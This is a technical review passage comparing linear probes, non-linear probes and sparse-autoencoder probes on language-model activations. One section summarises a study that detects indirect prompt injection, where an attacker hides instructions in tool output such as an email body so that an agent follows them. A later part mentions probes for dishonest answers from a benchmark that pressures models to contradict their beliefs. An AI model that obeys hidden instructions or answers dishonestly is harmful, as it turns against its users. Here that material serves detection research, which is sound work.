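The benchmark's standard comparison uses at most 1,024 training texts per task and tests the probes on new text of the same kind. Studies of a single task can use many more labels and a harder test, but they can't show whether a result holds for other tasks.

One such task involves agents, which are language models that use tools, for example to read and send email. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output, such as the body of an email, so that the agent will follow them. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an attack. The label does not depend on whether the agent obeys the hidden instructions.

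The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, to create 92 settings. Each setting combines instructions for the agent, a task environment (such as a Slack workspace) and a type of attack. They trained on 8 settings, and their strictest test used 16 settings in which the instructions, the environment and the attack were all new. For GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, they had 25,271 activations for training and 22,691 for the strictest test. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probe at each model's best layer had an AUC of 0.934 to 0.979 on that test. Random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59.

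These AUCs are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose each model's best layer by its score on the strict test itself. They are also less precise than you would expect from 22,691 test activations, because the activations all come from 16 settings and those from the same setting resemble each other.

The probes needed few examples to find a useful direction. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on 256 examples had an AUC of 0.909 on the strict test. On GLM-5.2, training on one setting instead of eight lowered the AUC only from 0.949 to 0.944. A complicated boundary between exposed and unexposed activations would probably require more varied training data. With very small training sets on Qwen3-8B, the AUC rose quickly on the training data but lagged on the strict test. Dong and colleagues interpret this gap, which narrowed as they added data, as reliance on shortcuts specific to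 the training settings.

Other probe architectures and training settings reportedly also performed well on held-out data. The results on this task are good evidence that a linear probe can be enough, but more than one kind of probe can easily find the signal.

They trained the linear probe on standardised activations using AdamW (Adam with weight decay), with five passes through the data, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.0001. For GLM-5.2, that makes about 2,000 steps. Each step changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so no weight can move much more than 0.2 from its starting value. Stopping this early limits overfitting, much as a penalty does. The same schedule might stop a neural network too early or too late, since its output depends on products of weights in different layers. A comparison under one shared schedule therefore shows which probe suits that schedule.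 Finding out which can predict best would require tuning each architecture separately.

### Predicting how often a model will succeed

Probes can also predict a quantity instead of a yes or no. In one common way of training language models to reason, the model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer, giving a reward $R$ of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline $b(x)$, ideally the model's average reward on problem $x$:

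$$A = R - b(x).$$

A correct answer then affects training much more if the model rarely solves the problem than if it nearly always does. The average reward is hard to estimate with little compute. One method has the model attempt each problem many times, and another trains a second language model, called a critic, to predict the reward.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaced the critic with a linear regression on activations. For one attempt at a problem, the probe's input has three parts:

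- the average activation over the last few tokens of the problem,
- the average activation over the last few tokens of the model's reasoning,
- three measures of how uncertain the model was about each token it wrote, averaged over the reasoning, the answer and the whole response.

The target is the average reward of the model's other attempts at the same problem. Leaving out the attempt that supplied the activations stops the probe from simply learning whether that attempt was correct.

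Choi and colleagues compared this probe, a linear regression, with critics as large as the language model itself, on four models and on datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. They trained both on the same attempts and tested them on new problems. The probe was competitive with the critics and often more accurate, but it also received activations and uncertainty measures from the model's attempt, which these critics did not. The experiment therefore shows that a simple method with informative inputs can match a far more flexible one with poorer inputs. It doesn't show whether a linear probe is better than a small neural network on the same activations.

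The researchers chose linear regression because it takes little enough compute to update at every training step. Noisy targets may be another reason to prefer it. During training they sample only two attempts per problem, so the target for one attempt is the reward of the other, which is either 0 or 1. If the model solves a problem half the time, every target for that problem is 0.5 away from the true success rate. A flexible probe has more ways to fit this noise than a linear regression, which has to average over many problems to find its weights.

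The best probe for this job can also depend on the metric. Choi and colleagues report both the correlation between predicted and actual success rates and the average absolute error. Take three problems that a model solves 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. Predictions of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 have a perfect correlation of 1 but an average error of 0.3. Predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 have a lower correlation of 0.97 but an average error of 0.07. The second set makes a better baseline because the training algorithm subtracts the predicted value. A higher correlation therefore doesn't necessarily make a probe more useful here, and neither does a higher AUC, which also stays the same when a constant is added to every prediction.

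### Finding the reasoning steps that matter

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used a neural network as their main probe in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They tested whether activations can predict which steps in a model's written reasoning are important. Roughly, a step is important if the model cannot reach the correct answer without it.

The study covered five reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers first measured how strongly each step influenced later ones, and labelled steps with too little influence on the answer as removable. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential, and labelled those left at the end as important. Steps deleted this way received no label. This leaves out many of the borderline cases, so the probe's accuracy over all steps would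 probably be lower than reported.

Each step was represented by one long vector, made by averaging the activations over the step's tokens at every layer and joining the averages. The vector has about 100,000 entries for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the five models. The neural network probe has 128 hidden units, so its first layer needs about 12.8 million weights for this model. On balanced test sets, where guessing would be right half the time, the probes were right at least 80% of the time. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the language model read a step without the problem and the reasoning before it.

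The same kind of network did worse than the full-context activation probe when the researchers used it on other representations of the text, including word counts and sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning). Because the architecture was the same, this is good evidence that the activations contain information the simpler representations lack. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a large language model, got at most about 60% right when asked to judge the steps from their text. That comparison is less even, because the probe learned from labelled steps and Gemini did not.

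These results don't show that predicting importance requires a non-linear probe. To test that, a researcher would need to train a linear probe on the same long vectors and tune it separately. A weighted sum over the whole vector can combine layers, as a neural network can. If a linear probe read only one layer and did worse, the missing layers could be the reason, because Nikankin and colleagues found that information about importance is spread across layers.

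### Concepts that lie along directions

The simplest explanation for the success of logistic regression is that language models represent many concepts along directions in their activations. On the 21 tasks where logistic regression has an AUC of at least 0.99, this explanation nearly restates the result. A weighted sum of the activations scores almost every positive test text above almost every negative one, so a direction that separates the classes exists and 1,024 texts are enough to find it. A non-linear method could raise the AUC on these tasks by at most 0.01.

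The architecture of language models is a reason to expect such directions. Each block of a layer first rescales the activation and multiplies it by weight matrices, which takes many weighted sums of its entries. A later layer can therefore use a concept more easily if a weighted sum can recover it. This argument is only suggestive, because a layer also contains non-linear steps that could recover a concept encoded in a more complicated way.

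Sparse autoencoders provide some independent evidence. In the SAEs Kantamneni and colleagues used for Gemma-2-9B, each latent computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and outputs zero unless the sum passes a threshold. Besides the "living room" latent, one latent detects places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. A direction learned without labels would be unlikely to do so well unless the model's activations already varied along it.

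A concept can lie along a direction without having its own dictionary latent. In one task, the probe had to predict whether a question about a story concerned someone's beliefs. The best single latent had an AUC of 0.638, while logistic regression on the raw activation reached 0.985, so a weighted sum was enough here too.

The choice of tasks also supports this explanation. Of the 113 tasks, 53 come from two earlier papers, Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* and Gurnee and colleagues' *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Both reported that linear probes worked, so a benchmark that takes nearly half its tasks from them will tend to contain concepts that linear probes can find. The methods might rank differently on tasks that combine several facts, such as whether exactly one of two statements is true.

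### Too few labels for flexible methods

Flexible methods need more data, and 1,024 texts is a small number beside 3,584 entries per activation. An idealised example shows how quickly the need can grow. Suppose an activation has $d$ independent entries with a variance of 1 within each class, and the class averages are a distance $\delta$ apart. A researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on $n$ balanced texts. The estimated gap between the averages has an error with variance $4/n$ in every entry, and these errors add noise to the probe's scores. On new texts, the scores of the two classes are about

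$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4d/n}}$$

standard deviations apart. With $\delta = 3$, $d = 3{,}584$ and $n = 1{,}024$, the separation is 1.88 and the AUC is 0.91. Unlimited labels would raise it to 0.98.

A probe can detect interactions if its inputs are the products of pairs of entries. There are about 6.4 million such products. If they contain the same amount of signal as the entries themselves, replacing $d$ with 6.4 million in the formula gives an AUC of 0.52. It would take about 1.8 million texts to bring the AUC back to 0.91.

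The problem is less severe for real probes, because a small neural network doesn't estimate a separate weight for every pair, and activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have entries. But the example explains why a non-linear probe might do worse than a linear one even on a task where interactions matter. With 1,024 texts, the gain from modelling interactions can be smaller than the loss from estimating them badly.

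Linearity alone can't explain why logistic regression beats the other four methods, because PCA regression is also linear. PCA regression can discard components that carry information about the concept, and boosted trees and nearest neighbours make poor use of a signal spread over many entries of the activation vector.

### Unequal tuning

The limit of ten trials per method favours logistic regression, which has only one setting to tune. Using layer 20 for every task could also favour it, because a non-linear probe might have its largest advantage at an earlier layer, before the language model has arranged the concept along a direction. But a non-linear probe at an earlier layer would be worth using only if it beat logistic regression at layer 20.

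Too few labels and too little tuning can't matter much on the easiest tasks, because logistic regression leaves almost no room for improvement. On the 11 tasks with an AUC below 0.9, either could plausibly explain why a non-linear method loses, and we can't distinguish the two from the published ranking.

Two further experiments on those tasks could test whether too little tuning or too little data held back the neural network and XGBoost. The first would keep 1,024 training texts and raise the number of tuning trials for both methods from ten to sixty or more. If they then overtook logistic regression, tuning was the problem. The second would keep the longer search and use ten times as many labelled texts, where the datasets allow it. If the non-linear methods caught up only then, they had lacked data. If logistic regression stayed level with them through both experiments, a weighted sum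 of the activations probably captures most of the information they contain about the label.

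## Simple probes against sparse autoencoders and other specialised tools

A logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B's raw activations estimates 3,584 weights, which is more than three for every text in a training set of 1,024. If the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already correspond to the concepts the model uses, a probe could estimate weights for only the few latents related to the label. With 16 latents, there would be 64 texts per weight. The SAE is also trained on far more text than anyone has labelled for the task, so its latents provide some information about how activations are organised before the probe is trained. In an early test of SAE probes in 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage over ordinary probes on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons.

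The main objection to SAE probes is that encoding loses information. An SAE reproduces an activation only approximately, and a probe that keeps 16 latents out of 16,000 or more discards most of what the SAE captured. An SAE probe can therefore beat a probe on the raw activations only if having fewer weights to fit helps more than the lost information hurts.

The previous section's formula for a difference-of-means probe shows how either a raw-activation probe or an SAE probe could do better, depending on the number of entries $d$, the number of training texts and the distance $\delta$ between the class averages. Suppose the raw activation has $d = 3{,}584$ and $\delta = 3$, and that encoding it and keeping 128 latents lowers $\delta$ to 2.5. With 1,024 texts, the raw probe has an AUC of 0.91 and the SAE probe 0.96. They have equal AUCs at about 3,350 texts, and with unlimited texts the raw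 probe reaches 0.98 while the SAE probe stays at 0.96.

The example favours the SAE probe in two ways. It assumes that we already know which 128 latents to keep, and it treats all 3,584 entries as independent. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which penalised logistic regression can exploit, so the raw probe should match the SAE probe with fewer labels than the formula implies.

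### Building an SAE probe

Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE probes as follows:

1. Run the language model on the training texts and store each last-token activation, as for any other probe.
2. Pass each activation through the SAE's encoder to get the amount $z_i$ of every latent.
3. For each latent, take the average of $z_i$ over the positive texts and over the negative texts, and compute the absolute difference
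$$D_i = \left|\, \bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-} \right|.$$
4. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest $D_i$, where $k$ is 16 or 128.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those $k$ numbers.

They chose 16 for probes that people could read easily and that might overfit less, and 128 for accuracy.

The ranking in step 3 is crude because it ignores how much a latent varies within each class. Suppose one latent averages 20 on positive texts and 18 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Another is 1 on every positive text and 0 on every negative one. The first ranks higher because its means differ more, although its AUC is only about 0.56 and the second's is 1. The ranking also scores each latent separately, so several that respond to the same thing can take up many of the 16 places. The L1 penalty can remove the duplicates afterwards, but it can't restore a latent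 that the ranking excluded. Keeping 128 latents reduces both problems.

The resulting probe is nearly a linear probe on the raw activation. As long as the same latents stay active, its score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with the weights restricted to combinations of those latents' encoder directions. The weights change when a different text activates different latents, so an SAE probe can represent some patterns that no linear probe can, including exclusive-or if the dictionary contains the right two latents. An SAE probe could therefore in principle beat logistic regression on the raw activation, even with unlimited labels.

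### Results with 1,024 texts

Kantamneni and colleagues first trained probes on all the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B in Google's Gemma Scope collection, varying the number of latents given to each probe, and compared average test AUC over the 113 tasks. SAEs with a higher L0, which use more latents per activation, produced better probes. Width hardly mattered, though narrower SAEs tended to do very slightly better.

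AUC also rose with $k$ on almost every task, and on most of them it rose smoothly. This is some evidence against the hypothesis behind SAE probes, which is that a handful of latents hold the concept. If they did, AUC would jump when those latents entered the probe and then level off. A few tasks show a sharp jump, but on the rest the information seems to be spread over many latents.

Probes did better with a high L0, which fits the objection that SAEs lose information. An SAE that uses more latents can usually reproduce more of the activation. But people value SAEs for describing an activation with only a few latents, and the settings that made the best probes were the furthest from that goal.

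For the main test, the researchers took the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths and added six SAE probes to the five baselines. An SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the six SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. If all eleven probes had been equally good, with similar errors, an SAE probe would have come first on about 62 tasks. The researchers also broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so some of the 14 may be easy tasks on which several probes ranked every validation text correctly. They acknowledge that they used test AUC to choose L0 and $k$, which would only have helped the SAE probes.

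Kantamneni and colleagues also list test AUCs on 46 tasks for logistic regression on the raw activation and for SAE probes with 128 latents on the same token. The last row is the average over all tasks.

| Question | Raw activation | SAE with L0 of 408 | SAE with L0 of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Is the message spam? | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
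| Does the athlete play basketball? | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Is the headline about Iran? | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.892 |
| Do the two sentences mean the same? | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.785 |
| Does the first sentence leave the second open? | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| Is the common-sense statement true? | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.689 |
| Is the medical text about a digestive disease? | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.501 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.908 |

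The raw probe beats the denser SAE's probe on 36 tasks, ties with it to three decimal places on nine, and loses on one, the common-sense statements. The SAE probe's lead on that task is 0.013, which could easily be luck, because an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.012 on a test set of average size.

The SAE probe trails the raw probe by a small margin, 0.015 on average, but the gap varies by task. It is never more than 0.003 on the seven tasks about two-word phrases, and it is largest, at 0.068, on judging whether two sentences mean the same. An SAE is trained to reproduce activations, and a latent for a common phrase may help with that more than a latent for how two particular sentences relate. Difficulty may also explain part of the pattern, because raw probes score almost perfectly on the phrase tasks, which leaves little room for a gap.

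### Newer designs and another model

SAE designs have changed a lot since 2023. The original kind keeps most latents at zero by penalising their size. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so the first part must work as a smaller dictionary on its own. If these changes bring latents closer to the concepts a model uses, newer SAEs should make better probes.

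Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight sparse autoencoder designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on layer 12 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 latents, and each probe used 16 of them. For each design, they used the L0 with the best average test AUC. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. With only eight designs, the correlation between date and score would have to be about 0.7 to reach significance, so this is weak evidence that nothing improved. The result does suggest that any progress was small compared with the differences between designs of the same age.

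The dictionaries for this test came from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs by Karvonen and colleagues (2024). SAEBench includes sparse probing (probing with a few latents) alongside tests such as making a model forget a topic. The probing study reports the same pattern in SAEBench, where newer designs do not consistently do better on most of the practical tasks. However, ranking SAE designs can't show whether they beat probes on raw activations, because every design could improve on the one before and still be worse than logistic regression.

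Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE with about 128,000 latents. SAE probes again had no statistically significant advantage over the baselines, though they did clearly better on a few tasks, which had not happened with Gemma. The Llama SAE had an L0 of only 55, and a denser one might have done better, as denser SAEs did on Gemma. The replication makes it less likely that the result is specific to Gemma, but it does not test the best SAE probe one could build for Llama.

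### How an early advantage disappeared

The same team reported the opposite in a 2024 online post, after a two-week research sprint. Across about 60 tasks and a range of training-set sizes, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training texts. With 30% of the training labels flipped, they beat it on at least 40% of the tasks. The researchers concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to the standard methods when labels were scarce or unreliable. In February 2025 they added a notice to the post, withdrawing that recommendation and calling their new results "substantially more negative".

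One reason for the change is that in 2024 they reported how often SAE probes won on test sets of 300 texts, and a method that is worse on every task can still win a fair share of such comparisons by chance. Suppose an SAE probe has a true AUC of 0.89 on every task, a baseline has 0.90, and the errors in their test AUCs have a correlation of 0.8. With 300 test texts, the SAE probe will still win about 20% of the time. With 1,945, the average size in the later study, it will win about 1% of the time. The researchers had also noticed in 2024 that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses on small training sets. An average includes the size of those wins and losses, which a count of wins ignores.

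The team also changed its selection method. In 2024 it chose the SAE that most often beat the baselines on test AUC. It also chose the best baseline for each task by test AUC, which it described as cheating in the baselines' favour, so the selection bias favoured both the SAE and the baselines. In 2025 it chose among all the probes by validation AUC.

The probes also differed. The 2024 version used 100 latents from a dictionary of a million, with an L2 penalty. Wider dictionaries had seemed better, but that advantage disappeared over 113 tasks. Because the tasks, probes and evaluation all changed together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the reversal.

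Kantamneni and colleagues also worked harder on the baselines, and they write that comparison with proper baselines overturned some of their early conclusions in favour of SAEs. They suspect a similar problem in the Anthropic result, where both kinds of probe combined information from many tokens by a method that suits latents better than raw activations. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets, but their SAE probes used many tokens while the ordinary probes used one.

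### Neurons, transcoders and more consistent dictionaries

Two papers from October 2026 use the 113 tasks to compare probes that use only a few features. They test whether a learned dictionary is the best source of those features. Their tables include no probe on the full raw activation, so they can't confirm or overturn the result above.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared learned dictionaries with neurons, the intermediate numbers in a part of each layer called the MLP. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, and they need no extra training because they are already part of the model. The dictionaries came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce the MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing the activation they receive. Researchers adopted SAEs and transcoders partly because individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things.

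The method was much the same as for SAE probes, with the $k$ neurons or latents that differed most between the classes and an L1-penalised logistic regression. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the positive and negative values of a neuron as two separate features. These are the average AUCs for four of their nine pairs of model and transcoder:

| Model | Neurons, $k=1$ | Transcoder, $k=1$ | Neurons, $k=16$ | Transcoder, $k=16$ |
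|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Neurons had a higher average than latents in all nine pairs and at every $k$. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single neuron beat a single latent by more than 0.005 on 79 tasks and lost by more than 0.005 on 15.

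The size of the neurons' lead over transcoders is less certain than its direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the layer for each task by its test AUC, which makes all the averages somewhat too high. They also report a second set of averages for $k = 1$, in which the lead on Llama-3.1-8B is 0.011 instead of 0.040. The second set doesn't appear to split neurons by sign, which could explain part of the difference, but some of the transcoder averages differ as well. Neurons are at least level with transcoders in both sets, which weakens one argument for dictionaries by showing that probes can read a few features at a time without them.

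The other paper starts from a problem with SAEs themselves. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts can learn quite different dictionaries, so a latent that helps a probe in one may have no counterpart in the other. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tried to fix this by changing how the latents are computed. An ordinary SAE's encoder calculates all the amounts in one step. Their method, ConSDL, instead searches for the best amounts for each activation $x$ separately, by minimising

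$$\tfrac12 \,\lVert x - Wa - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary items, $a$ holds the amount of each, $b$ is a constant vector and $\lambda$ sets the penalty that keeps most amounts at zero. It then re-estimates the non-zero amounts without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and discourages items that are active together from becoming near-copies of each other.

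On artificial data with a known dictionary, the search recovered information that the one-step encoder had missed. In one setting, recomputing only the amounts while keeping an SAE's dictionary fixed raised the correlation between the recovered and true amounts from 0.83 to 0.98. On activations from two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries were also more consistent between training runs than those of six existing designs were on average. The average cosine between matched items was 0.84, 17.6% above the average for those designs.

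None of this improved prediction on the 113 tasks. The tests used two small language models, and these are the average AUCs with the one or five most useful latents:

| Method | Pythia-160M, 1 latent | Pythia-160M, 5 latents | GPT-2 Small, 1 latent | GPT-2 Small, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
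| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| iSAE | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Apart from MP-SAE, every method is within 0.03 of the others. If inaccurate amounts or unstable dictionaries were the main limit on SAE probes, ConSDL should have had a visible lead. It might have one with more latents or a larger model, but Choi and colleagues did not test either. The result also shows that a dictionary can improve in a way that matters for interpretation while its probing scores stay the same.

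### Prediction as a proxy

Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs are meant to break an activation into readable parts, including concepts that no one thought to label, rather than to make predictions. Labelled tasks test concepts that someone already has in mind, and supervised probes are hard to beat on those. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that probing is only a proxy for what SAEs are meant to do. They add that even a perfect list of the model's own concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggest testing this on small models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features.

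Shabalin and Piotrowski provide good evidence for the reply. They found that the tasks on which transcoders beat neurons were consistently about two-word phrases, so they built 1,500 more of these tasks. To make them hard, they used texts containing only one of the two words as negative examples. On Gemma-3-4B's first six layers, probes with eight neurons had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, about as good as the transcoder's. The researchers then took the best single feature for each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. That text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder latents and almost never for neurons.

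On Qwen3-4B, two transcoders had similar AUCs on the phrase tasks, but the best latent's top text contained the phrase 21.7% of the time for one and 2.6% for the other. AUC could not distinguish a dictionary with latents for many of the phrases from one with hardly any. A probe can score well using features that are only correlated with the label, so a benchmark of AUCs can miss what SAEs do best.

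The hope that meaningful latents would make concepts easier to learn was still a specific prediction, and it failed with ample data. If probing is the wrong test, SAEs need to succeed at some other task that is equally hard to fake. Kantamneni and colleagues describe mixed results on other tasks. One study used SAE latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier. In another, switching off latents was the best way to stop a model writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data was scarce. But one study found SAE latents worse than neurons at separating facts about geography, and another found them less effective than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous biology. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues found SAEs uncompetitive for steering, which means changing what a model writes by altering its activations. Steering and forgetting are different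 tasks from predicting a label, so these failures don't all follow from the probing result.

Someone who wants a readable probe can replace the raw activation with 128 latents, which lowers AUC by 0.015 on average across the 46 tasks and by much more on some. But few people will read 128 descriptions, and a probe with 16 latents, which is easier to inspect, usually scores lower. The descriptions can also be wrong. For example, the latent that detects places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 has the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

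## Tests with few, unbalanced, wrong or shifted data

If SAE latents are useful to a probe, they should be most useful when labels are few or wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by repeating their comparison under four kinds of difficulty:

| Difficulty | What they varied | Test texts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 | Standard | Best-of-set |
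| Unbalanced classes | 19 positive shares from 0.05 to 0.95 | Same share as in training | Best-of-set |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped labels from 0 to 0.5 | Correct labels | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Shifted text | 8 tasks with altered text | 300 altered texts per task | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

SAE probes gave no average gain in any of the four tests. In the first two, adding SAE probes to the baselines made no meaningful difference at any training size or class balance, although an SAE probe had the best validation score on up to 40 of the 113 tasks. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes had a lower average AUC in all four tests. The researchers repeated the first three tests on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no gain.

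The published averages don't show how each of the five baselines performed. The first two tests report the result of whichever baseline did best on validation texts, and the other two use only logistic regression. We therefore mostly have to infer how well nearest neighbours, boosted trees and neural networks each perform on bad data. *SAE Probes Benchmark* runs the baselines with few or unbalanced labels and saves a separate file for each method, so anyone can use it to compare them in those two cases.

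### Very small training sets

With one positive and one negative training text, several baselines reduce to nearly the same probe. The two errors in the formula for logistic regression's weights are equal and opposite, so the weights point along $a_+ - a_-$ whatever the penalty. PCA regression has a single component, which lies along the same line, so it ranks new texts identically. Nearest neighbours scores a new text by which of the two training texts is closer, which gives the same boundary but only two possible scores and so usually lowers AUC. XGBoost gives every text the same score, because the lowest min_child_weight in the search requires four texts per leaf, so a split needs at least eight.

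With 3,584 independent entries and class averages three standard deviations apart, the earlier formula gives a difference-of-means probe an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance, with 2 training texts. The AUC rises to 0.58 with 16 texts, 0.72 with 128 and 0.91 with 1,024. As before, real probes should need fewer texts than the formula predicts.

With the smallest training sets, most methods rank the validation texts perfectly. Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, preferring the narrowest dictionary and then the larger number of latents, so how often SAE probes won on validation means little here. This rule does not explain the lack of a gain in test AUC, though. It made the researchers use SAE probes more often, so any real advantage on new texts would have raised the test AUC.

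### Few positives among many negatives

Unbalanced classes make validation less reliable. With 1,024 labelled texts, 5% of them positive, an 80/20 split leaves about ten positives for validation. At a true AUC of 0.9, the standard error of the validation AUC is then about 0.066, compared with 0.022 for balanced classes. SAE probes had the best validation score more often at extreme class shares, but chance could explain this, since six of the eleven candidates were SAE probes.

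In that experiment, a lower positive share also means fewer positives. Someone monitoring a language model for rare misbehaviour instead has a small, fixed number of positives and can collect as many negatives as they like. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the extra negatives are worth using. They compared probes trained on equal numbers of each class with probes trained on more negatives, using 1,750 negatives for spam emails and 340 for dishonest answers. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. All the main test sets were balanced.

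These are the average gains from adding negatives for the five probes with the highest AUCs. Recall is the share of positives a probe flags when it also flags 1% of negatives.

| Task | Positives | Gain in AUC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

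The gain in AUC nearly disappears once there are 50 positives, but the gain in recall on the honesty task remains. Recall at a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring negatives, and a larger sample of negatives contains more such texts.

A difference-of-means probe shows why extra negatives help and why the help has a limit. If each entry has a variance of 1 within a class, the error in the estimated difference has variance

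$$\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}$$

per entry. With five texts of each class this is 0.40, and with five positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.20, the same as with ten of each. For this probe, then, even unlimited negatives are worth no more than doubling a balanced training set. Doubling matters a great deal at five positives but probably very little once a task as easy as spam detection has a hundred. Logistic regression can gain something more, because the negatives show which directions vary widely among ordinary texts.

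Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the classes so that the few positives counted as much in total as all the negatives. They also had GPT-4o-mini write variations on the real positives. For the five best probes, doubling the positives in this way worked best and raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real positives. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

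The extra negatives were less useful when the probes were tested on a set of spam text messages instead of emails like those in training. With 1 to 10 positives, they raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered AUC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. Training on thousands of ordinary emails may fit a probe to features of ordinary emails that don't apply well to text messages.

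### Wrong labels

Random errors in validation labels lower every probe's measured AUC by a predictable amount. Suppose the classes are balanced and a share $\rho$ of each class has the wrong label. Take one text labelled positive and one labelled negative, and let $A$ be the probe's true AUC:

- With probability $(1-\rho)^2$ both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair as labelled with probability $A$.
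- With probability $\rho^2$ both labels are wrong, and the probability is $1-A$.
- With probability $2\rho(1-\rho)$ exactly one label is wrong. Both texts then belong to the same class, and the probability is 0.5.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{measured AUC} = 0.5 + (1-2\rho)(A - 0.5).$$

A probe with a true AUC of 0.9 therefore measures 0.66 when 30% of the labels are wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues stopped using validation AUC to choose between methods in this test because, they argued, corrupted labels would make the choice arbitrary. By the formula, it is fully arbitrary only when half the labels are wrong. With fewer wrong labels, the better probe still has the higher measured AUC on average, but the difference between two probes is multiplied by $1-2\rho$, and sampling error grows. With 205 validation texts, the standard error rises from about 0.022 at an AUC of 0.9 to about 0.038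 at 0.66. In the earlier example of two probes with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.89 and correlated errors, the worse probe's chance of scoring higher rises from 24% with clean labels to about 43% with 30% of them wrong. Restoring the original reliability would take about 18 times as many validation texts. At this training size, validation is informative when a few labels are wrong, but close to useless for separating similar probes at $\rho = 0.3$.

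When a fraction $\rho$ of the training labels are flipped, each class average in a difference-of-means probe includes some texts from the other class, so the difference between the averages shrinks to $(1-2\rho)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. Its direction is still right on average, but the estimation error stays about the same size, so it is larger relative to the difference. In the formula for the probe's AUC, this has the same effect as replacing the $n$ training texts with $(1-2\rho)^2 n$ correctly labelled ones.

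| Share of labels flipped | Measured AUC of a 0.90 probe | Measured size of a 0.020 gap | Clean labels equivalent to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.016 | 655 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.012 | 369 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.008 | 164 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.004 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0 |

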